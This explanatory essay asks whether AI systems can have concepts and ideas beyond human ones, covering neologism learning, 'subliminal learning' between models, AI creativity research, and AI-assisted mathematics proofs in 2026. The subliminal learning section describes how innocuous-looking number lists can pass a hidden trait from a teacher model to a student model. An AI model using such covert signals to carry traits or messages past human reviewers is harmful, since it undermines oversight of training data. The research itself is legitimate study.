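*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) recommends coining words for concepts that machines have and people don't. It grants that existing words may be able to describe any such concept, but the description could be long and awkward. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house every time, but would find it much harder to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

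The researchers tested their idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only that word's numbers until prompts containing the word produced the kind of answer they wanted.

One of the new words stood for variety. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7. Its guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the target after 100 attempts, whereas random guesses would have had over a 99% chance after 40. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

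In that experiment, the researchers taught a machine a human concept and also tried to learn one from it, namely what Gemma rates as a good answer. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma answered effusively when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, and refused to provide a recipe when they asked for one that was extremely *not* good. The effect on Gemma's scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The researchers learned that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which is easy to say in ordinary English.

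In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for Gemma that stood for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the new word moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, and a stronger model condensed the replies into an English description. Putting that description in the prompt instead of the new word moved the answers 83% of the way, so for these concepts ordinary English worked almost as well as a specially trained word.

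Single English words generally worked less well, but one gave a surprising result. In an informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer" to various questions, Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, shrank from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call words like this "machine-only synonyms". An English word can therefore affect models in a way few English speakers would expect, but the effect in this case was shorter answers, which people already have a concept for.

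The most difficult concept tested was an answer to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the prompt included five examples, and 67% of the time with a trained word. People can define this concept in one sentence, but they would struggle to tell which of two answers fits it just by reading them. Someone with access to Gemini's probabilities could calculate which one fits. A person can understand what the concept means without being able to apply it unaided.

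### Signals that people can't read

Models can also develop ways of using human language that people don't understand. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who first trained programs to communicate in human language and then rewarded them for success at a task that didn't depend on good language. The programs' messages drifted from ordinary usage but remained useful to the programs.

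In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a more surprising effect, which they called "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and run their own versions. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of them. Although the training data never mentions cats, in some cases the student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

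One proposed explanation is that a model can't always make one word or number more likely without changing the chances of unrelated ones. The instruction to love cats slightly alters which numbers the teacher chooses. Training the student to make the same choices can then make "cat" more likely. Another group found that the effect disappears if training skips the places where the teacher and student would have chosen different numbers.

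Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of training that leaves the model's original numbers fixed and learns a limited set of adjustments to add to them. In one test, they tried to pass a preference for wolves to a model called Qwen. With Qwen's standard opening instructions in both training and testing, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best setting. When they left out the instructions during testing, the share was only 12.9%. The effect usually weakened if the set of adjustments was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's numbers. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found subliminal learning in some of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it carries out this kind of training, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

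Subliminal learning shows that harmless-looking text can carry a signal from one model to another. But the signal doesn't convey an idea to people, who could read all 10,000 lists without suspecting that cats were involved. If a statistician decoded the lists, they would find that the teacher preferred cats, which is easy to understand. The student acquires this preference because training changes its internal numbers directly, not because it follows the meaning of the text, and the effect depends on the teacher and student being closely related models. A human reader isn't similar to the teacher in this way, so there is no reason to expect the preference to pass to them.

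## How could a model trained on human writing go beyond it?

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns only to predict text, most of it written by people. Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, says AI sceptics commonly argue that such a program can at best reshuffle ideas people have already had. Goedecke isn't persuaded, because people also make new ideas out of things they have read and experienced.

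A model trained on human writing could in principle write any text at all, because it gives every possible next word some probability, however small. Many of its longer sentences are probably new. The objection that it can't go beyond its training data is more serious when it concerns ideas. If a model makes familiar ideas likely and everything else extremely unlikely, it could run for centuries without writing an important new one.

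The sort of newness we want also matters. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes three kinds. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within existing rules, such as an untried chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the invention of non-Euclidean geometry as an example. Mathematicians dropped Euclid's rule about parallel lines and got consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

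Boden, a philosopher, thinks AI can model all three kinds of creativity. But *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that current training methods can give language models combinational or exploratory creativity at most, because the models depend on the text they learn from.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, puts the worry in geometric terms. A lamp near a wall casts a patch of light with a curved edge. From a few measured points on the edge, you can estimate where it runs between them (interpolation) or further along the wall (extrapolation). You might also realise that the patch is a slice through a cone of light that fills the room. Ord calls this "hyperpolation", generalising into a dimension that none of the data covers, and connects it with Boden's transformational creativity. Ord thought that AI systems were bad at hyperpolation, and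 saw a hint of this in their apparent failure to produce any new results in mathematics or science. They have since produced many, but a result can be new without changing any rules, as transformational creativity does.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three judges each get 70% of cases right, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one judge. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone.

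A language model's output can work as a similar vote among the many people who wrote its training text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training small language models on written records of online chess games between players rated no higher than a chosen limit. When the limit was 1000 or 1300, the models played at a level of about 1500.

This worked only with a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most probable next piece of text. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move about as often as the people in its data did, including the blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, such a model can't do better than the best player it learned from. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the most popular move. If six players in ten find the right move and the other four each blunder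 in a different way, the right move is the most popular, so the model almost always plays it.

The method failed with a limit of 1500, where the model played no better than the strongest people in its data. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in this dataset's moves, so a vote had fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. They also point out that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't devise. The most popular move is one people already play, so this is a modest kind of exploration, even if a whole game of such moves might be new.

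### Combining what different people know

Voting doesn't help when most people are wrong in the same way. But people tend to write about what they know, so a model can often learn an answer from the few who have it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training models on paragraphs about a fictional world from simulated experts. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model could learn nearly all of them, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

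Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, the model might be asked which river ran through a person's home town, when one expert knew which town the person came from and another knew which river ran through that town. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It got over 60% right when it could write down the intermediate step (here, the name of the town), because this split the question into two that individual experts could answer.

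The models in these experiments were small, and a person could easily make the connections once the two facts were side by side. The Erdős problem about points one unit apart needed a much harder connection, between plane geometry and a distant part of number theory. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom writes that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise his construction in a particular direction, and know the relevant number theory. If one mathematician in twenty met each condition, independently of the others, one in 160,000 would meet all four.

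Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor, believes that the mathematicians who studied the model's proof could have found a counterexample themselves with a similar amount of work. But nobody had a reason to gather them to look for one. This is combinational creativity, and it can produce important results. A model has an advantage here because one program has learned from the writings of people who never spoke to each other.

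### Training against a verifier

Averaging and combining both start from what people wrote. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts itself according to a score, can add information that doesn't come from human writing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that software can check the outcome and supply the score in tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the software scores them, and the training program makes the successful ones more likely. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone has solved the problem that way before.

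Researchers disagree about how far this takes a model beyond what it could already do. A model that solves a hard problem once in 100 tries will usually fail on a single try, but it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. If training improves the results of single tries without letting the model solve more problems over many tries, it has mainly made the model more reliable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes cases where training reduces the range of problems a model can solve, because the model settles on one approach and loses others that used to work occasionally.

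One reason is that a verifier can reward only successful attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has none to make more likely, so the model learns nothing from the problems that are hardest for it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can build new abilities by getting better at steps they can already do. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete a ten-step argument about once in 165 tries. If practice raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will complete the argument about 60% of the time. The finished argument may be one that neither the model nor any person had produced before, even though no individual step is new. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity, because the verifier's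 rules stay fixed while the model gets further within them.

### Searching where people wouldn't

A verifier remains useful after training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its developers can run that many, discard the failures and publish the success. OpenAI (2026) got the Erdős result while testing a model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Daniel Litt says in the mathematicians' remarks that people choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best independent work by AI had come from going through whole lists of problems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample to the Erdős conjecture and made no progress. He suggests that a model may have an advantage because it can keep going through long, unpromising calculations that would overwhelm a person.

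However, the number of possibilities soon becomes too large for any computer to search. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If a hint takes *k* yes-or-no choices to specify, someone without it may have to try up to 2*ᵏ* possibilities, which is about a thousand for ten choices and a trillion for forty. Gowers thinks the Erdős result needed only short hints, starting with one to look for a counterexample. He thinks some earlier human breakthroughs needed much longer ones. But he expects AI progress to continue and doubts that people will be able to explain away every future success as easier than it looked.

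In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, Heninger (2024) attributes the apparent creativity of AI to search. Heninger thinks people, unlike neural networks, can have ideas that aren't recombinations of earlier ones. Chess programs found strategies new to grandmasters, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game. But Heninger counts these as combinations of chess moves, which computers can search quickly.

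This makes the objection much weaker, since one could equally call every proof a combination of symbols. Heninger replies that some inventions can't come from search because there is too much to search through. In Nicaragua in the late 1970s, a new school brought together deaf children who had no shared language. Within a decade, a few hundred of them had created a sign language with its own grammar. Heninger thinks this happened too fast for them to have searched through possible gestures.

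Models avoid a blind search, which would certainly have been too slow, by mostly trying things that their training makes likely to work. Even evolution, which has no such guidance, doesn't have to try everything. Ord describes how it reached eyes and wings through small changes to DNA, with the environment testing each result.

It is less clear that search can produce transformational creativity. A program could vary the axioms of geometry and use Lean to check what follows from them. But Lean can't show which of the resulting geometries are worth studying, and most arbitrary changes would produce nothing interesting. Heninger would be surprised if a model trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry, which is non-Euclidean. Today's general models aren't a fair test because their training text already covers hyperbolic geometry.

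Ord discusses AI systems that turn a photograph into a short film. A single photograph contains no information about how things change over time, but the systems learned this from many examples of images and what happened next. Similarly, human writing contains many accounts of people changing the rules of a subject, so a language model might learn something general about how to do it.

### The pull towards familiar ideas

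A model that predicts text well gives a high probability to what people usually write, which makes it reliable but can also make it conventional. Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote because it favors the most probable answer. This removes blunders from chess, but it also removes rare good ideas. If one researcher in fifty would propose a promising experiment and most would propose a fashionable one, a vote would never choose the promising one.

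Artiles and colleagues think models approximate what the existing research community would say, which would explain why Claude repeated itself so much when they asked it for research ideas. They instead searched directly for overlooked ideas that still make sense, in a region they call "the alien space of science".

The researchers started with 16,068 papers about language models, published at major conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarised the methods in each paper and split the summary into short statements about individual techniques or mechanisms. One statement, for example, is that a single unit in a neural network can respond to several unrelated things, such as text and dog faces. Software grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". The average paper contains three or four of them.

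Any three of the 273 atoms form a possible research idea, which gives 3,353,896 candidates. Artiles and colleagues scored all of them for coherence and availability.

The coherence score, *C*(*S*), estimates whether a set of atoms *S* could plausibly belong in one paper. It comes from a small model that learned to predict the atoms in real papers, much as a language model predicts words. For atoms *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the score is the average of three log probabilities:

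*C*(*S*) = ⅓ × (log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₃ given *a*₁ and *a*₂))

The availability score, *A*(*S*), estimates whether existing researchers are in a position to think of the combination. A second model represents each candidate combination, and each of 39,791 authors' past work, as a list of numbers. It learned to give similar lists to atoms that the same people tend to use. *A*(*S*) is the median similarity between the candidate's list and those of its ten closest authors.

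To check this score, the researchers tested the model on authors whose work was not used in training. For each one, they hid three atoms that the author had used in different papers but never together. The model then compared this combination with ones from other authors. It scored the author's own combination higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the score contains some information about what a person could think of, but it is far from precise.

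The final ranking rewards high coherence and low availability:

*F*ᵦ(*S*) = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Unavailability is −*A*(*S*). Artiles and colleagues convert both scores to the number of standard deviations above or below average before combining them. Suppose one candidate scores 2 for coherence and 0.5 for unavailability, while another scores 0.5 and 2. With β = 0.2, the first ranks higher, with a combined score of 1.7 against 0.8. The second ranks higher at β = 0.7, the value they chose, by 1.55 to 0.95. They kept the 300 highest-ranked combinations, and Claude turned each into a short proposal.

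### Counting distinct ideas

For comparison, the researchers gave the list of atoms to Claude and to Google's Gemini and asked for novel but feasible combinations. Each model chose 300 combinations, once through separate requests and once in a single long answer.

The researchers then measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. Two ideas have a similarity of 1 if they use the same three atoms, 0.5 if they share two, 0.2 if they share one, and 0 if they share none. For *n* ideas, these similarities form an *n* × *n* table. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the table divided by *n*, which show how the variety is spread across independent directions. Three hundred copies of one idea score 1, and 300 ideas with no atoms in common score 300. Two ideas that share two of their three atoms score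 about 1.75.

| Source of the 300 combinations | Vendi score | Combinations sharing at least two atoms with another |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 250.4 | 8.0% |
| Method of Artiles and colleagues | 225.2 | 51.3% |
| Claude, single answer | 197.9 | 81.7% |
| Gemini, single answer | 182.7 | 94.0% |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97.4 | 94.0% |
| Claude, separate requests | 56.5 | 96.3% |

Claude repeated itself much less when it had access to its earlier choices, so the lack of that access caused most of the gap between its separate answers and the researchers' method. Asking for many ideas at once can therefore give a good deal of variety.

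Random choice produced the most variety, so a high Vendi score is useful only if the ideas are also good. Human raters gave the random combinations an average of 3.75 for overall quality, not far below the 4.03 they gave both Claude's ideas and the new method's. Each average came from just ten ideas, each rated once. Claude also wrote up the proposals for every method, and may have made even arbitrary combinations sound sensible.

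The researchers then had an automated system develop ten ideas from each source, run small experiments and write reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas focused on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, but eight of the resulting reports did. None of the reports based on the new method's ideas shifted towards interpretability. A model can therefore keep moving towards familiar subjects after it has chosen an idea, as it works out the details.

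### Predicting the papers of 2025

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their scores could predict later research. They rebuilt their system using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations. They then looked for the 10,000 highest-ranked combinations, less than 1% of the total, among the 2,424 that appeared in papers from 2025.

A random selection would have included about 21 of the 2,424 combinations. Ranking by coherence alone found 762, or 35.9 times as many, but 733 of these had appeared in earlier work. The score mostly picked out combinations that researchers keep returning to, which is useful for predicting a field but shows little about finding ideas the field has overlooked.

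In 1,411 of the combinations from 2025, the three atoms had never appeared together in any earlier paper in the collection. Using coherence alone found 29 of these strictly novel combinations, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability (β = 0.4) raised this to 40, or 3.24 times chance. The researchers tried eleven values of β, so with counts this small, part of the improvement could be luck. Even then, the list missed 97% of the strictly novel combinations. With β = 0.9, it found no combinations from 2025 at all.

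A match also shows only that the ranking picked out a paper's ingredients. One 2025 paper, about making models write faster, used a combination of three ingredients that ranked 1,489th by coherence and first when β was 0.5. A reviewer had called the paper's approach novel, but the researchers still had to work out how to use the ingredients together.

The test is also poorly suited to the ideas the method is meant to find. If nobody in a field is positioned to think of an idea, it probably won't appear in a paper the following year. Its absence could mean that the idea was bad, or that the method had correctly identified it as unavailable to the field. Artiles and colleagues accept that stronger evidence will take years to collect.

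Even then, the evidence would concern only combinational creativity. People had written about every atom, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't add a concept that the literature lacks. How much this limits the method depends on the size of the atoms. With 273 atoms for a whole field, a computer can rank every set of three, but the atoms leave out much of what makes a paper original. If each atom were a single word, almost any future paper would be a combination of them, but there would be far too many combinations to score.

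## What has AI found in mathematics that people had not?

Mathematics is a good place to look for ideas that people had not reached, because a computer can confirm a proof before anyone understands it. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems people solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, they solved about three a year, with no mention of AI. In the first eleven months of 2026, researchers announced solutions to thirteen, all with AI's help.

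The most famous of the thirteen is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

### How far the primes stray

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *n*, about one number in log *n* is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in fourteen. Adding up 1/log *n* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498.

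Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that the primes never stray too far from the expected pattern. More exactly, the hypothesis is that the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x* grows hardly any faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million.

Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which they extend to complex numbers. The error depends on where this function equals zero. A zero with real part β contributes an error that grows roughly like *x*ᵝ. If the hypothesis is true, every zero has real part ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so each contributes an error that grows roughly like √*x*. The generalised version makes the same claim for a family of related functions, which describe, among other things,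 how the primes divide up between the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but few mathematicians doubted it. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, and hundreds of published theorems assume it.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and its generalised version. The note does not contain the proof, which came separately as a set of Lean files. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a psychiatrist's history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs, gives the total as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

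Other people confirmed the result in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four conditions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier. The formal statement must be correct, the files must compile, they must prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof must be valid.

The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. People then ran several independently written proof checkers on the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

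The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported successful checks of all five main theorems, including the generalised version, on the day of the announcement. Rubinstein (2026) ran similar checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. One program checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no step uses its placeholder for unproved results.

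### Counting each prime a thousand times

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To prove a limit on how many solutions an equation can have, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If that polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions.

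Repeated zeros lower the limit on the number of solutions. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at *x* = 3, which counts as two zeros. If the polynomial of degree 100 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution, there can be at most 10 solutions.

Mathematicians can check whether a zero of a polynomial is repeated by differentiating, since a repeated zero is also a zero of the derivative. But whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Alpöge needed a substitute. Ideas from a simplified version of the problem led him and Claude to theta lifts.

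A theta lift takes a function called an automorphic form and builds another with a different collection of symmetries. A sine wave has a simple symmetry, because it looks the same after a shift of 2π. Automorphic forms have much larger collections of symmetries, and number theorists use them because they encode facts about whole numbers.

Alpöge and Claude applied theta lifts one after another, with each lift acting like an extra unit of multiplicity. To study the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts. Alpöge picked this out as the suggestion of Claude's most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

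*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) shows the effect of the chain's length. Liu uses the first power of two that is at least √*x*, which is 1,024 when *x* is a million. The argument bounds a single determinant from above and below. A determinant measures the volume of a box, which may be slanted and have many dimensions. The volume can't be more than the product of the lengths of the sides, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from arithmetic, for much the same reason that a whole number other than 0 is at least 1 away from 0.

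Let *R* be the amount by which a weighted count of the primes exceeds its prediction, multiplied by a known factor, and let *m* be the number of lifts. Apart from a tiny correction, comparing the two bounds gives

*A* − 3*L* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L* + 2*I*

The quantity *A* appears in both bounds, and *L* and *I* are allowances for error. Cancelling *A* and rearranging gives *R* ≤ (4*L* + 2*I*)/*m*. The excess of primes counts *m* times, just as each solution counted ten times in the example of Stepanov's method. If the excess were too large, the upper bound would fall below the lower one, which is impossible.

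Most of the proof sets up the two bounds and shows that *L* and *I* are small enough. Dividing by about √*x* then gives the accuracy that the hypothesis requires. With a chain of only *x*^(1/3) lifts and the same allowances, the method would limit the error in the count to about *x*^(2/3), or 10,000 for primes up to a million. A much longer chain couldn't work, because mathematicians already knew that the error sometimes gets about as large as √*x*. So the chain's length looks natural in hindsight, as Alpöge also remarks.

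*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the proof needs to limit only how far the count can rise above its prediction, not how far it can fall below, because a zero in the wrong place would make the count repeatedly swing in both directions.

### Who contributed what

Alpöge says that he chose the strategy and found the setting in which it might work, and that Claude then outpaced him. Much of the argument uses automorphic forms with especially large collections of symmetries, a subject he says he has little mastery of. The work took about six weeks from 6 October, the date of the first step in his timeline.

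The Lean checks confirm the proof, but this account is the only evidence of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. He also warns that some of the technical descriptions paraphrase a summary by Claude and that he may have to correct them.

If the account is roughly right, neither Alpöge nor Claude would have found this proof alone at the time. Alpöge had a plan he had been preparing for since he was a student, and Claude contributed a working knowledge of fields he hadn't mastered and at least one important idea about how to use them.

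### From code to something readable

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, made with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) quotes the accompanying notice, which describes the proof as "a rewriting" of Alpöge's. The compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is less than 1% of the original length. It passed six proof checkers the next day. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

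Other people began to write the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of models from three companies. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, and the inequality from thirteen claims. The claims are in classical terms that a number theorist can read, but the guide doesn't prove them. By the end of November, Liu had a complete written proof of about 700 pages, which follows Sernau's arrangement and doesn't rely on the Lean code.

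A much larger count that has also circulated, 250,000 pages, refers to a document that Alpöge generated for his own amusement and considered unreadable. It began by explaining that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½. Pagel, however, gives the count as Alpöge's own estimate of the length of a version that humans could read. A model can produce that much text when it spells everything out, and Liu's version is about 350 times shorter.

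The length of a Lean proof is also poor evidence that its argument is strange. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in more than 13 million lines, as Fukui notes. But Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed a proof of the theorem in the 1990s, and specialists understand that proof well.

Before AI, mathematicians already had proofs too large for anyone to read. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Fukui points out that no referee ever read all of it. But each part had a human author who could answer questions about it, whereas large parts of Alpöge's archive had no such person when he released it.

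Liu's written proof may not show that people have caught up. Liu used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for drafting, reasoning and checking, so a reader can't tell how much of the argument any one person understands. On 29 November, Liu's group and a company called AxiomMath separately extended the result to a wider class of functions. They used the same basic strategy but carried it out differently. This is more encouraging, because adapting an argument to a new case is a sign of understanding, though a weaker one when a model may have done some of the adapting.

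On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Fukui thinks fuller acceptance, by mathematicians who have read and absorbed the proof, is still to come.

### An idea that people absorbed within days

People understood another result from autumn 2026 much faster. Suppose you have 300 switches and a long list of rules, each involving three of them, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting would take 2³⁰⁰ attempts, a number with 91 digits.

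Better methods existed, but in the worst case they still took exponential time, meaning each extra switch multiplied the work by some fixed factor greater than 1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could avoid this. Researchers assumed it in many proofs that other problems are hard.

In October 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a method for solving 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method without human input. OpenAI's version came with a proof in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

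The refutation seems to be an idea that people overlooked. They could understand it and improve on it almost at once, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why they had missed it for about 25 years. Perhaps few researchers spent long trying to disprove the hypothesis because they had built so much on it. But a short proof can still be hard to find, just as the factors of an RSA number are, so the speed of the simplifications doesn't prove that the idea was easy to find.

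### Fluids and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force pushes it. The proof is 166 pages long, and nobody is known to have read it in full.

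Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model working with little supervision) found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work. This suggests that finding the proof took too much work for people, though some of the agents' work was surely duplicated or wasted.

It is less clear how much of the idea came from AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and proved that the speed can become infinite without any outside force, also with a lot of help from AI.

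OpenAI's largest release is the hardest to classify. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. A problem that needed only one prompt may have stayed open mainly because no suitable expert had spent time on it, and its solution would then be an overlooked idea.

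Pagel says most of OpenAI's results are unintelligible to humans and that few people, if any, fully understand them. So many manuscripts appeared at once that most have probably had very few careful readers. Slightly under half came with Lean proofs, and readers have to find any mistakes in the others themselves. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error.

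Fukui describes how Lean can expose a gap that readers miss. Fukui had written a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer who doubted the proof suggested putting it into Lean instead of looking for the mistake. Fukui, who had never used Lean, did this with the help of AI coding agents and found that the last step depended on a claim the manuscript had never proved.

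### New ideas, or known ideas from more fields?

Many mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a deep new insight. Zador counts Terence Tao among them in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. In March 2026, Tao said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October, five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, he said a proof was still out of AI's reach.

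Zador, a neuroscientist, thinks the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person could. On this view, models succeed by searching known mathematics in many fields at once.

Zador used Claude to map five proofs that people or models had written in Lean, to see whether machine proofs are broader. AI found two of the proofs, on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, and people found the other three, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Software grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics, then assigned each Lean file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it.

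The Riemann proof scored highest on both of Zador's measures. It covered 12 fields, by a count that gives less weight to fields with few steps. When one step used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time.

Zador warns that the map was generated automatically by someone who isn't a mathematician, and that its sorting was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Such labels can be unreliable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a separate map of the same archive, uses a different program to predict each file's field, and its predictions match a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. Two machine proofs are also too few to show a general difference, especially since one of them solved a much harder problem than most human proofs do.

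Even a perfect map of this sort couldn't show whether the proof contains a new kind of mathematics, because the software has to put every file into one of 35 existing fields. If Claude had invented a new field, the software would have put that field's files into whichever existing field had the most similar names.

Pagel argues that models solve these problems much as a research team does, rather than by brute force. They propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims, try to prove each one and abandon dead ends. Pagel also thinks the millions of lines almost certainly contain connections or techniques new to mathematicians, though nobody knows where they are.

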